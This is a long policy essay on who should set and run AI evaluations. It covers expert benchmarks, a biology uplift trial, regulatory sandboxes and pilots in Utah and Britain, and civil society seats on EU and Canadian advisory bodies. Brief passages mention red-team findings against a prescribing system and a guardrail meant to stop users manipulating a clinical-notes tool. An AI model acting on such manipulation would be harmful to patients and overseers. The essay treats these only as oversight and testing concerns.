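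Unlike chemistry questions, AI safety research questions often have no known answer to check against, and experts may barely agree on them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark to test whether models can pick the better of two research proposals. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and had a language model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

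Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. It reached 68 per cent only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement at 77 per cent. They think this estimate is slightly too low because they often had to compare scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

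The 77 per cent therefore applies to the clearest cases, after the designers had set aside most of the disagreement. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs questions with a defensible answer, but a funding committee or a safety institute cannot set aside its hard cases in the same way. If three such researchers had to choose between two ordinary proposals, the outcome might depend mostly on which three were chosen. Discussion resolved some disagreements caused by simple errors, such as misreading a proposal, but others came from real differences of opinion about which techniques would work.

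### Exam scores and trials of real use

Even a perfect exam measures only what a model knows, while governments worry about what people can do with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for skills a person would need to misuse biology. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group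 had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

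The exam result and the trial result can both be correct, because laboratory work takes manual skill as well as knowledge of the right procedure. Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of finding the right procedure from 30 to 60 per cent, but only one novice in ten has the manual skill to carry it out. The effect would be obvious on a written exam, but in the laboratory the success rate would rise only from 3 to 6 per cent. Two groups of 77 novices would then produce about two and five successes respectively, and chance could easily produce or hide a gap of that size.

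Hong and colleagues suggest other reasons. Experts write exam questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and participants with AI asked for the correct materials no more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

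So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is not evidence that AI gives no help. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and it left out several obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

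Specialists also misjudged the outcome. In a survey before the results, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. Both figures were too high, the second by a wide margin. If governments had relied on expert opinion and exam scores alone, they would have expected a much larger effect than the trial found. But such trials take months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Written exams will therefore probably remain the quicker warning, with occasional trials to check how to interpret the scores.

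### Who chooses the risks and who sees the questions

Critics who accept that specialists write better questions can still object that a closed group will define safety too narrowly. People tend to look for the dangers they have studied. Virologists and security researchers will ask whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but they may never consider whether a nurse on a night shift can see a warning. The EU's Scientific Panel concentrates on general-purpose models and large-scale risks, so it is more likely to examine the model behind a hospital's chatbot than the dosing software used on its wards.

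Governments can also narrow or shift the definition without public debate. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the network's American institute aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims may be legitimate, but they differ from protecting patients. The network does look beyond catastrophes, though. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree evaluations should cover different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work in one language and fail in another.

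The main reply to the critics is that openness can cause harm. Readers might learn some dangerous knowledge from a published test of it, and they can copy a published method for getting past a model's safeguards. Humanity's Last Exam banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so its open contest could not test the knowledge that worries governments most. Publication also spoils tests because developers may train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Canada's institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, argues for telling the public as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding hazardous details.

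This reply justifies restricting who sees the test questions, but not who chooses the risks or sets the pass mark. A government could openly decide that a model must not double a novice's chance of completing dangerous laboratory work, and let campaigners, scientists and companies debate that limit. A vetted team could then write and run the test in private. Some results would also have to stay private, at least for a time, because a detailed list of a model's most dangerous strengths would help attackers choose which model to use.

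Hong and colleagues' trial shows that careful publication is possible even in a sensitive field. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and authorised release of the results. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a seat on the board. The funders could comment on the study's design but had no authority over it. For tests that must stay secret, a second vetted team that had not helped write the questions could check the answers, as Zhai and colleagues' reviewers did for the public exam. The second team would catch factual errors, but if its members came from the same few professions as the first team, they might well share its view of which dangers are worth testing.

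## The case for testing by sector regulators

People who want sector regulators to lead the testing start with how a model is used. A vetted team can find out what a model knows about drugs, but patients are harmed through a particular product in a particular place. The same language model might sort a bank's complaints, where a mistake could lose a few hours, or suggest doses on a hospital ward, where it could harm a patient. Regulators of medicine and finance already have legal powers over firms, hold records of past incidents and know which specialists to ask. A general AI body would have to build most of this from scratch.

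In Britain, for example, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device, so its manufacturer must monitor it after sale even if there is no law specific to AI. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) find that existing US law on performance measurement and procurement already gives government agencies a mandate to evaluate the AI systems they buy. By contrast, they describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. They see a lack of independence and resources as the main obstacles to agencies using these powers well.

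### Trials, sandboxes and committees

Sector regulators have three main instruments. In a supervised trial, a company tests its product on patients or customers under an agreed plan before the regulator approves it. A regulatory sandbox is a limited permission to try out a product, or a rule, while the regulator watches. An expert advisory committee gives the regulator specialist advice. The usual division of power differs between them:

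| Instrument | Who sets the test | Who sees the data | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised trial | The company proposes a plan; the regulator and an ethics committee can demand changes | The company, its investigators and the regulator | The regulator can refuse approval or ask for another trial |
| Sandbox | The company and the regulator agree on terms | Both of them, and sometimes outside auditors | The regulator can pause or end the permission, if it gave one |
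| Advisory committee | The regulator chooses the question | Members see what the regulator shows them | The regulator can act on a warning or ignore it |

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first medical AI system that works without a specialist's oversight. It looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues asked 14 experts how researchers should run trials of such systems, using a trial in young people as the example. Two of the experts specialised in patient advocacy and one came from the AI industry. As well as accuracy, the panel's recommendations covered how the tool compares with existing care, how it performs in different clinics, and whether patients flagged by the software can get treatment, without which detection does little good.

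### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne treatment. Nolla describes it as the first pilot in which an American state regulator has let AI issue initial prescriptions. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may prescribe only certain low-risk topical treatments, such as creams. It must block or refer elsewhere anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

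Such permission requires signatures from both the Office of AI Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians. A company can propose its own safety benchmarks, but both bodies must approve them after hearing from clinical reviewers. The state publishes the agreement.

Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages of oversight:

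- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before it takes effect. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the software prescribes directly. A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the software has passed to a human.

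Nolla can move up a stage only if it reaches 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, has no serious adverse events and gets written approval from the state. Otherwise it stays at its current stage. It must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end the agreement at any time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm.

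Nolla and the state share the data unevenly. Nolla sends the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, escalations and complaints. Outside auditors can examine Nolla's decision logs with patients' identities removed. Nolla's agreement with the state is public, so anyone can see what the company has to report.

A rare error could still pass through all three stages. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software mistakes another skin disease for acne in one patient in 1,000, and that a physician who reviews the case always notices. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such error is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. If the second stage takes in another 500 patients, the chance is 61 per cent for that stage and 55 per cent for all 600 patients. The physicians would therefore be more likely than not to reach the third stage without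 having seen the error.

Suppose Nolla treats 2,000 new patients a month in the third stage. About two of them would get the wrong treatment each month, but a random monthly sample of 200 cases would have an 82 per cent chance of including neither. After nine months the software would have misdiagnosed about 18 people, and there would still be a 17 per cent chance that none of them had appeared in a sample.

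Even an error that physicians catch may not stop the software from passing. One rejected prescription among the first 100 leaves agreement at 99 per cent, well above the pass mark, and cannot cause an adverse event because it never reaches the patient. Software can also reach the pass mark by luck on so few cases. If it agreed with physicians 93 per cent of the time in the long run, it would have about a 29 per cent chance of scoring 95 or more out of 100. The Utah Office of AI Policy set a stricter test for Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

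Utah can defend the lower mark because a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong psychiatric drug. The calculation also leaves out some safeguards. Patients have weekly check-ins and can reach a physician at any hour, and Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The stages should catch common faults early, while few patients are exposed. To catch rare faults, the state depends heavily on patients noticing that something is wrong, which is hard for someone whose disease has been misdiagnosed as acne.

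### The medical board's objection

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions, shows that a regulator can fail to use its professional network. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only once the system was live. In April it called for an immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that it consults practising specialists on every healthcare agreement. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office declined to suspend the pilot because it found the software to be "operating safely at the standard of care".

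The evidence after about three months was thin. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Physicians were still authorising every request, so the absence of incidents showed that the software was safe under their supervision, but not what would happen once they stopped checking each request.

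The board now has a working group that reviews proposals before approval, and the office's director told KSL that board members had helped develop the Nolla pilot. The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. Originally the software could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely requested drug might have reached that phase with hardly any reviews. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately.

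Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects to the staged design because human review becomes occasional just as the software starts to act alone. But if physicians had to approve every prescription forever, the software would save them little time, and Utah could never find out whether it can work without them. As a compromise, Utah could base the number of cases physicians review in each stage on the rarest error it wants to detect. Physicians would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 error at least once.

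### AI Airlock and AI Live Testing

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs AI Airlock, a sandbox that puts no patients at risk. The MHRA uses it mainly to find where the rules for medical devices don't fit AI. For the second phase, which began in April 2025, the regulator chose seven products from 51 applications, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The companies and the regulator wrote the test plans together. Three products went through both tests on data and workshops, and the other four through workshops only. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data, or ran the software alongside normal care without influencing it.

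One of the three was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its makers had added a safeguard to stop users from manipulating it into doing tasks outside its purpose. The safeguard worked in virtual tests but made no significant difference in the real-world test, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. Virtual testing alone would have given a misleading result. The report also says that notes with out-of-scope content fell from about 39 per cent without active guardrails to 20 per cent with them. That is hard to reconcile with the first finding unless other guardrails accounted for most of the drop.

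The Airlock's findings are also relevant to Utah's reliance on physicians. TORTUS was precise enough that workshop participants expected its users to check its notes less carefully over time. The MHRA concluded that companies should not assume human review will stay equally effective, and suggested watching for signs such as shorter review times. In Utah, a physician who has approved 95 sound acne prescriptions in a row may likewise check the next one less closely.

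The Airlock does not grant licences, so a product cannot lose one by doing badly there. This may make companies more candid, and an independent evaluation found that participants valued the open discussion. They were less satisfied with the results, and wanted the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clear guidance. Patient representatives joined the workshops, but the MHRA's list of groups on its expert committee does not include patients. The evaluators recommended a bigger role for patients. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page reports 11 innovators over the first two phases and invites applications for a third, which the MHRA launched on 6 October 2026. The MHRA says the government is providing £3.6 million over three years.

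The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, goes further and lets firms test AI on real customers. Its AI Live Testing programme admitted its first group of firms in October 2025. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that a second group of eight, including Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and Experian, started testing in April 2026. Their uses include investment guidance, credit score information and software that makes payments on a customer's behalf. The firms get advice from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai.

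Consumers' clearest role so far was in the FCA's consultation on the scheme, before testing began. According to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the 67 respondents included civil society groups, financial firms, academics and large technology companies. Outsiders can already judge the programme's rules, but they cannot judge its results until the FCA publishes more. In April, the FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice by the end of 2026, and it plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

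### Regulators without enough testers

All these schemes need people who understand both the software and the sector, and regulators have few of them. The State of Utah, in its *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board, asks members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The board has 11 members, judging by the signatures on its April letter. Utah also plans to have approved outside evaluators vet new proposals, and the FCA relies on Advai.

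The Coalition for Health AI, a US group, includes hospitals, universities and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In late 2023 its leaders, writing with an FDA official and another federal official, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI and monitor it in use. The FDA could hardly check by itself how each product performs in every hospital, whereas large hospitals have patient data and some of the necessary staff.

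Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that this would let big institutions judge their competitors' products. Some of the hospitals that might run laboratories also develop AI or partner with companies that do. Critics feared that a start-up would have to pay its rivals for a certificate and show them how its product works. The coalition replied that the laboratories would be voluntary, that it did not want to take over the FDA's job, and that laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers they tested.

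This reply answers only part of the criticism. Disclosure helps a hospital decide whether to trust a certificate, but a voluntary certificate becomes compulsory in practice if hospitals refuse to buy without one. More importantly, a regulator with no testers of its own cannot tell whether a laboratory is too lenient with a partner or too harsh on a rival. It would need at least enough staff to repeat a sample of the tests. Hiring a contractor, as the FCA does, carries less of this risk if the contractor answers to the regulator and does not sell the kind of product it tests.

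The coalition's director of strategy and policy also sits on Utah's advisory group for healthcare AI, along with academics, physicians, a state legislator and a partner in an investment firm. One advisory seat does not give the coalition control, but a small office with 40 proposals to assess may find it hard to disagree with the people who help it read them.

### Products that fall between regulators

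Sector regulators can test only what the law assigns to them. The MHRA has no authority over software that does not count as a medical device, and it is hard to tell which software counts. One company in the Airlock, Numan, makes a chatbot and monitoring system for people who want to lose weight. Workshop participants found that its features might each look like harmless wellness support, but that the personal advice, long-term memory and test results reviewed by clinicians together made it look like a medical device. A company that adds such features one at a time could turn its product into a medical device without making any single change that would prompt a review.

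General-purpose models cause the opposite problem, because several regulators can each be responsible for a part. If one model runs both a bank's investment guidance and a hospital's dosing chatbot, the FCA might test the first product and the MHRA the second, without either necessarily examining the underlying model. An update to the model may change both products at once, and companies in the Airlock said that such changes are difficult to trace to a particular event. If the bank notices that the model has started to misread decimal points, the hospital needs to know, but the bank reports to a different authority. Regulators could share incident reports, or they could leave tests of the model itself to an AI safety institute and concentrate on its uses. The Airlock's expert committee already includes people from the data protection and care quality regulators, which helps within healthcare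 but not between a hospital and a bank.

Regulators also answer to governments that want AI adopted quickly. British ministers want the National Health Service to be the most AI-enabled care system in the world, and their plan for regulators includes "challenging risk aversion". The health department shares this aim and funds the Airlock. Utah's office has a legal mandate both to protect the public and to foster innovation. An official who has announced a pilot as a national first may find it awkward to shut the pilot down a few months later.

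But delay can also harm patients. Utah's director points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers, and Nolla's adviser argues that dermatologists who see fewer acne cases would have more time for melanoma. Medicines regulators are used to weighing both kinds of harm. A regulator can resist political pressure more easily if it has published the pass mark in advance, as Utah does in its agreements, because anyone can then see whether it has approved a company that fell short.

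## The case for reserved seats for civil society

Anyone can check whether a company has met a published pass mark, but someone has to decide where to set it. Supporters of reserved seats argue that these decisions are as much about rights and acceptable risk as about engineering, so companies, specialists and officials should not make them alone. For example, New York's audits of hiring software leave out disability, so disabled applicants can get less protection even when every calculation is correct.

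Civil society organisations can already comment on draft standards, but supporters of reserved seats want these groups to be present when others decide which risks to address and which methods to use. Guaranteed places would also let the groups plan their work in advance. Supporters want public funding for the groups that fill the seats, since a small disability organisation, for example, gains little from a seat if it cannot spare anyone to attend.

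### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The EU has written a version of this idea into law. The European Commission's *Article 67*, an annotated copy of the legal text, describes an Advisory Forum that advises the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission appoints the members for two-year terms from people and organisations with recognised expertise in AI. It must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small firms and others. Five bodies are permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

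The Forum must meet at least twice a year and may set up subgroups. It prepares opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission", so the bodies it advises largely choose the questions. The Scientific Panel has more freedom in one respect, since the AI Act lets it alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model without a request. The Forum must publish an annual report on its activities, and could presumably use it to list subjects on which it was not asked for advice.

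The Forum has a firmer right on standards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum when preparing a request for standards and when drafting common specifications, the rules the Commission can write itself if standards fall short. However, the Commission made and amended its request for the current AI Act standards before the Forum existed. The right will matter more if the Commission also requests standards for general-purpose models. A consumer group on the Forum could then argue for a missing requirement before any committee started drafting.

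The Forum started late. The Commission invited applications from 17 July to 14 September 2025. By April 2026 it had still not named the members, and 30 organisations and five individual researchers protested in a letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Disability Forum. They complained that the AI Office had not properly answered their questions about the timetable.

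The letter's signatories wrote that, in the meantime, the AI Office and the AI Board were discussing bans, high-risk systems and fundamental rights mostly between themselves. Outsiders could contribute through informal consultations, but often needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how its institutions work. Groups that work with the people most exposed to AI's risks often have neither. The uncertainty also made it harder to raise money and keep staff available.

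The Commission appointed 174 members on 1 June 2026, from more than 700 applications, and the Forum first met on 19 June. By then it was too late to advise on several decisions. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) lists among them guidelines on prohibited and high-risk systems and the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. Nobody can know whether the Forum's advice would have changed any of these. But the delay harmed companies with their own Brussels offices less than groups that had counted on the Forum for access to policymakers.

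At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office also presented topics it might want advice on, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* mentions no formal opinion and does not give the majority required for a decision. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that two days after the meeting, leaders of the Forum and the Scientific Panel discussed with the AI Board how the three bodies could work together.

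### How far 36 votes go

ECNL counts 36 of the 174 appointed members, or about 21 per cent, as representing registered non-profits. It regards these as the groups that work for rights and the public interest, and objects that they hold so few seats.

Whether a fifth is too little depends on how one reads "balanced". The AI Act names five kinds of member: industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, civil society and academia. An equal division among the five would give civil society about 35 seats, almost exactly ECNL's count. But three of the five are commercial. If commercial and non-commercial members each had half the seats, and civil society and academia split the non-commercial half equally, civil society would have 43 or 44. The Act sets no number, so the Commission can defend the current figure and ECNL can reasonably ask for more.

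The 36 could not block a decision alone under the most common voting rules. The figures below illustrate a case in which all 174 appointed members vote, the permanent members do not, and the 36 vote together.

| Share of votes needed to pass | Votes in favour needed | Votes against needed to block | Allies the 36 would need to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 88 | 87 | 51 |
| Two thirds | 116 | 59 | 23 |
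| Three quarters | 131 | 44 | 8 |
| Four fifths | 140 | 35 | 0 |

The other 138 members hold 79 per cent of the votes, so the 36 could block a proposal on their own only if passing it required close to four fifths of the votes. They would need 52 allies to pass a proposal of their own by simple majority, and might find them among academics or small firms that distrust large ones.

The number of members may matter less than how the Forum treats disagreement. CEN's definition of consensus, which takes account of sustained opposition from any important group, could in principle protect 36 members better than a vote would. The Forum could also publish minority views alongside the majority's opinion. Commission officials could then see, for example, that every disability organisation had opposed a recommendation, and not only that it had passed by 120 votes to 54.

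The make-up of the subgroups also matters, because 174 people can hardly draft anything together. A subgroup of 20 with the same make-up as the Forum would include about four people from non-profit organisations. If those four had no time to attend, the subgroup could still send a text to the full Forum, where members who had not followed the work would struggle to rewrite it.

The figure of 36 is only a rough guide, since an organisation's legal form does not prove that it has a public-interest mission. Trade associations are often non-profits too. Small Business Standards, for example, represents companies but must be a non-profit to qualify for its role in European standard-setting. A university researcher who has spent years documenting discrimination by welfare software, on the other hand, would probably count as academia. The number of members who would side with consumers or workers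 against industry could therefore be higher or lower than 36, and would change with the subject.

### Paid places in standard-setting

The Forum can comment on a request for standards, but JTC 21 writes them. There the EU has an older system of guaranteed access. Its 2012 regulation on standardisation provides for European organisations to represent four interests that standards committees might otherwise neglect, and allows the EU to fund their work:

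- ANEC represents consumers.
- ECOS represents environmental interests.
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers.
- Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small and medium-sized firms.

These organisations can send experts to the working groups and comment on drafts, but national standards bodies cast the votes. The organisations' influence therefore depends on persuading other experts early and national bodies later. Even so, ANEC and SBS both contributed to EN 18286.

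The four categories date from a time when standards mostly concerned products such as toys, machines and boilers. None is dedicated to human rights, patients, disabled people or migrants. A trade union can object to hiring software that rejects disabled applicants, but a group that campaigns against border surveillance has no obvious sponsor in any of the four categories. Such groups can try to join a national committee or ask an organisation from one of the four categories to make their case.

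The grants pay for expertise that membership fees might never cover. They also make the organisations partly dependent on the EU institutions, whose policies they may need to criticise. An organisation that gets most of its income from the Commission might hesitate to oppose a standard that the Commission is eager to cite. Multi-year grants with published criteria would reduce this risk, as would funding from someone other than the officials who receive the advice.

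Groups without such grants face the barriers that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, described in its 2023 report *Inclusive AI governance*. Standard-setting takes a lot of time and money, its procedures are hard for newcomers to follow, and the discussions require technical knowledge that few rights organisations have.

Time alone can keep a small group out, as a rough calculation shows. If following one strand of JTC 21's work takes half a day a week, that is 26 days a year, or 4 per cent of the total working time of an organisation with three employees who each work 220 days. The organisation might just manage that. But the Commission's request covers ten areas, and following all of them would take 260 days, which is more than one full-time job and about 40 per cent of the organisation's working time. A large software company could assign a different engineer to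 each area with little effect on its other work.

Some of this has improved since 2023. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which tries to bring in people whom standards committees usually miss. A newsletter that ETUC publishes under the group's name makes the procedures less obscure by explaining how they work and how outsiders can comment. But the group does not pay people for their time, and experts still have to keep working drafts confidential, which makes it difficult for a small organisation to ask its members or a friendly engineer what a clause would mean in practice. The option to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry may also leave less time to persuade national bodies that a draft needs changes.

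The Advisory Forum does not solve the money problem either. CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025) describes participation as voluntary and unpaid, although members are expected to attend meetings, join working groups and write contributions. The rule applies to everyone, but a volunteer may lose a day's pay by attending, while a company's compliance officer still draws a salary. Meetings that people can join online, like the one in November, at least save members the cost of a trip to Brussels.

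When the Commission launched a separate Civil Society Platform in November 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that civil society groups too often face "financial strain" (The Brussels Times, *EU launches civil society forum amid fears of shrinking democratic freedoms*, 2026). The platform is for regular talks with 30 organisations on subjects such as democracy, equality and the rule of law. It might give civil society groups another chance to raise AI policy, but it also adds more meetings for the same few employees to attend.

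### Who may speak for whom

Critics of reserved seats can point out that nobody elects consumer organisations to write rules for the public, and argue that parliaments already represent citizens while campaigners speak mainly for themselves and their donors. Supporters can reply that parliaments often leave the hardest judgements to standards committees, whose members voters did not choose either. A company's engineer on JTC 21 has no better democratic credentials than a campaigner. Even if this reply is sound, it justifies including civil society but does not settle which organisation should get the seat.

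One answer is to require a mandate, meaning formal authority from those an organisation represents. Under the 2012 regulation, an organisation like ANEC must have the backing of national consumer organisations in at least two thirds of the member states. That is 18 of 27, so up to nine countries may have no organisation that backs it. The rule stops a small office in Brussels from claiming to represent Europe's consumers on its own authority.

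But a general mandate gives little guidance on particular choices. Consumers who authorise ANEC to speak for them have not said whether a dosing chatbot should give more false alarms or miss more dangerous doses. ANEC's staff have to use their own judgement or take the time to consult their members. Requiring a fresh mandate for every clause would probably stop them from contributing at all.

Other organisations neither have nor claim a mandate. A research and advocacy group such as AlgorithmWatch can find discrimination in a system without having the victims as members. Its claim to a seat rests on its evidence and arguments, much as an academic expert's does. The two kinds of organisation can disagree. A union might accept software that monitors warehouse workers if the company negotiates over its use, while a privacy group might want to ban it. If a committee has only one seat for civil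 society, whoever fills it has to choose between these positions.

Reserved seats can also reproduce inequalities within civil society. Amnesty International, a global organisation, signed the April letter alongside Danes je nov dan, a small Slovenian institute. If both applied for the same seat, Amnesty could probably show a longer record of work on AI and promise more staff time. The AI Act's requirement of recognised expertise in AI and the lack of pay both favour applicants like Amnesty. A selection committee might well choose the stronger application every time and end up with few members who work directly with the people affected.

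National representation is just as uncertain. In *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, Brejlová presents the appointment of Lukáš Benzl, chair of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, as giving the Czech Republic a voice on the Forum. Benzl may well know Czech conditions better than most other members. But the Commission chose members as interested parties with expertise, not as national delegates, and the head of an AI association has no obvious mandate from Czech patients or workers.

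Some people have no organisation that could apply for a seat. A country may lack a digital rights group, and people wrongly refused a benefit by software may never learn that others had the same experience. The Forum can invite outside experts and other interested parties to its meetings, which could fill some of these gaps. For instance, it could pay a legal advice centre to describe the complaints its caseworkers see. The caseworkers would have no vote, but they could contribute without following two years of meetings.

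### Canada's National AI Council

A dispute in Canada shows what can happen when a government reserves no seats for civil society. On 2 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the country's AI strategy. The council's remit includes safety and the protection of democracy, so it may influence model testing and standard-setting, although it does neither itself.

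Later that month, a campaign called AI by All published an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaign had sorted the council's members by sector and found many from government, academia, finance, technology and consulting, but "no clearly designated representation from civil society or community-based organizations". The government's announcement also did not identify seats for Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people. The letter argues that such groups offer a separate kind of expertise because they are close to communities and can speak for people who will never enter an AI laboratory or a boardroom.

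The membership list largely supports the complaint. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) reports 13 members, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Sanja Fidler, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the venture investor Jordan Jacobs, the former bank chief Louis Vachon and Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare. None of the 13 appears to have joined as the head of a union or of a consumer, disability or Indigenous organisation.

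However, several members of Canada's council have worked on the public risks of AI. Bengio founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and Valérie Pisano has led Mila, a non-profit research institute in Montreal. The council might therefore have some civil society members if they are classified by their organisation's legal form, as ECNL did for the EU's Forum. AI by All counts none, because neither organisation was set up to represent a community. AI by All's method is better for identifying who speaks for the people affected, though it depends more on the judgement of whoever classifies the members.

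*AI Strategy Taskforce*, a page from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), says the group that advised on the country's AI strategy in 2025 included members of industry, academia and civil society. The group worked within a 30-day national consultation, which AI by All considers inadequate. The AI by All letter asks for permanent participation instead of "consultation after major decisions have already been shaped".

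AI by All treats Indigenous peoples separately from other groups. First Nations, Inuit and Métis have their own governments and constitutional rights, so it calls on the federal government to design their participation with them, nation to nation. These governments can give a representative a clear mandate, which "youth" or "equity-seeking groups" cannot easily do.

The letter's other demands would be hard to fit into a small council. It names nine kinds of participant, from labour and disability communities to independent media and human rights organisations. One seat for each would raise the council from 13 members to 22, not counting any Indigenous seats, though some of the categories overlap. To keep the council small, a government could let the groups elect two or three people between them, but those people would have to speak for organisations with quite different aims. It could instead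 create a larger body like the EU's Forum, where more groups would have a seat but each would have less influence.

New members might not control what the council discusses. Carney will "play an active role" in setting its agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026). His involvement could give the council's advice more weight than that of most advisory bodies. But a union representative who wanted to discuss software that monitors workers would still need Carney, or enough other members, to agree to add it to the agenda.

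## The case for giving affected people a say in decisions

Campaigners on an advisory body speak for people who are not on it. Some critics of present arrangements want the people who are harmed by an AI system to have a direct influence on which risks testers look for, what the pass mark is and whether the system is deployed. In the hospital, patients themselves would have some power over the dosing chatbot, as well as the groups that represent them.

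Supporters argue that affected people may know things that professionals and advocates do not. They also argue that affected people may have a claim to influence decisions that could harm them, even if they have no new information to offer. Supporters often make both arguments at once, but the two need different evidence and support different arrangements.

### Knowledge and fairness

*Which Humans?*, a paper for the American Computing Research Association (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the argument that affected people have useful knowledge with the example of software that helps child welfare agencies decide where to place children. It argues that if developers leave out caseworkers, foster families and young people in care, the software can lead to decisions that endanger the children and drive caseworkers out of the job. For instance, a foster child might know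 that a placement that looks ideal on file would mean losing the one teacher they trust.

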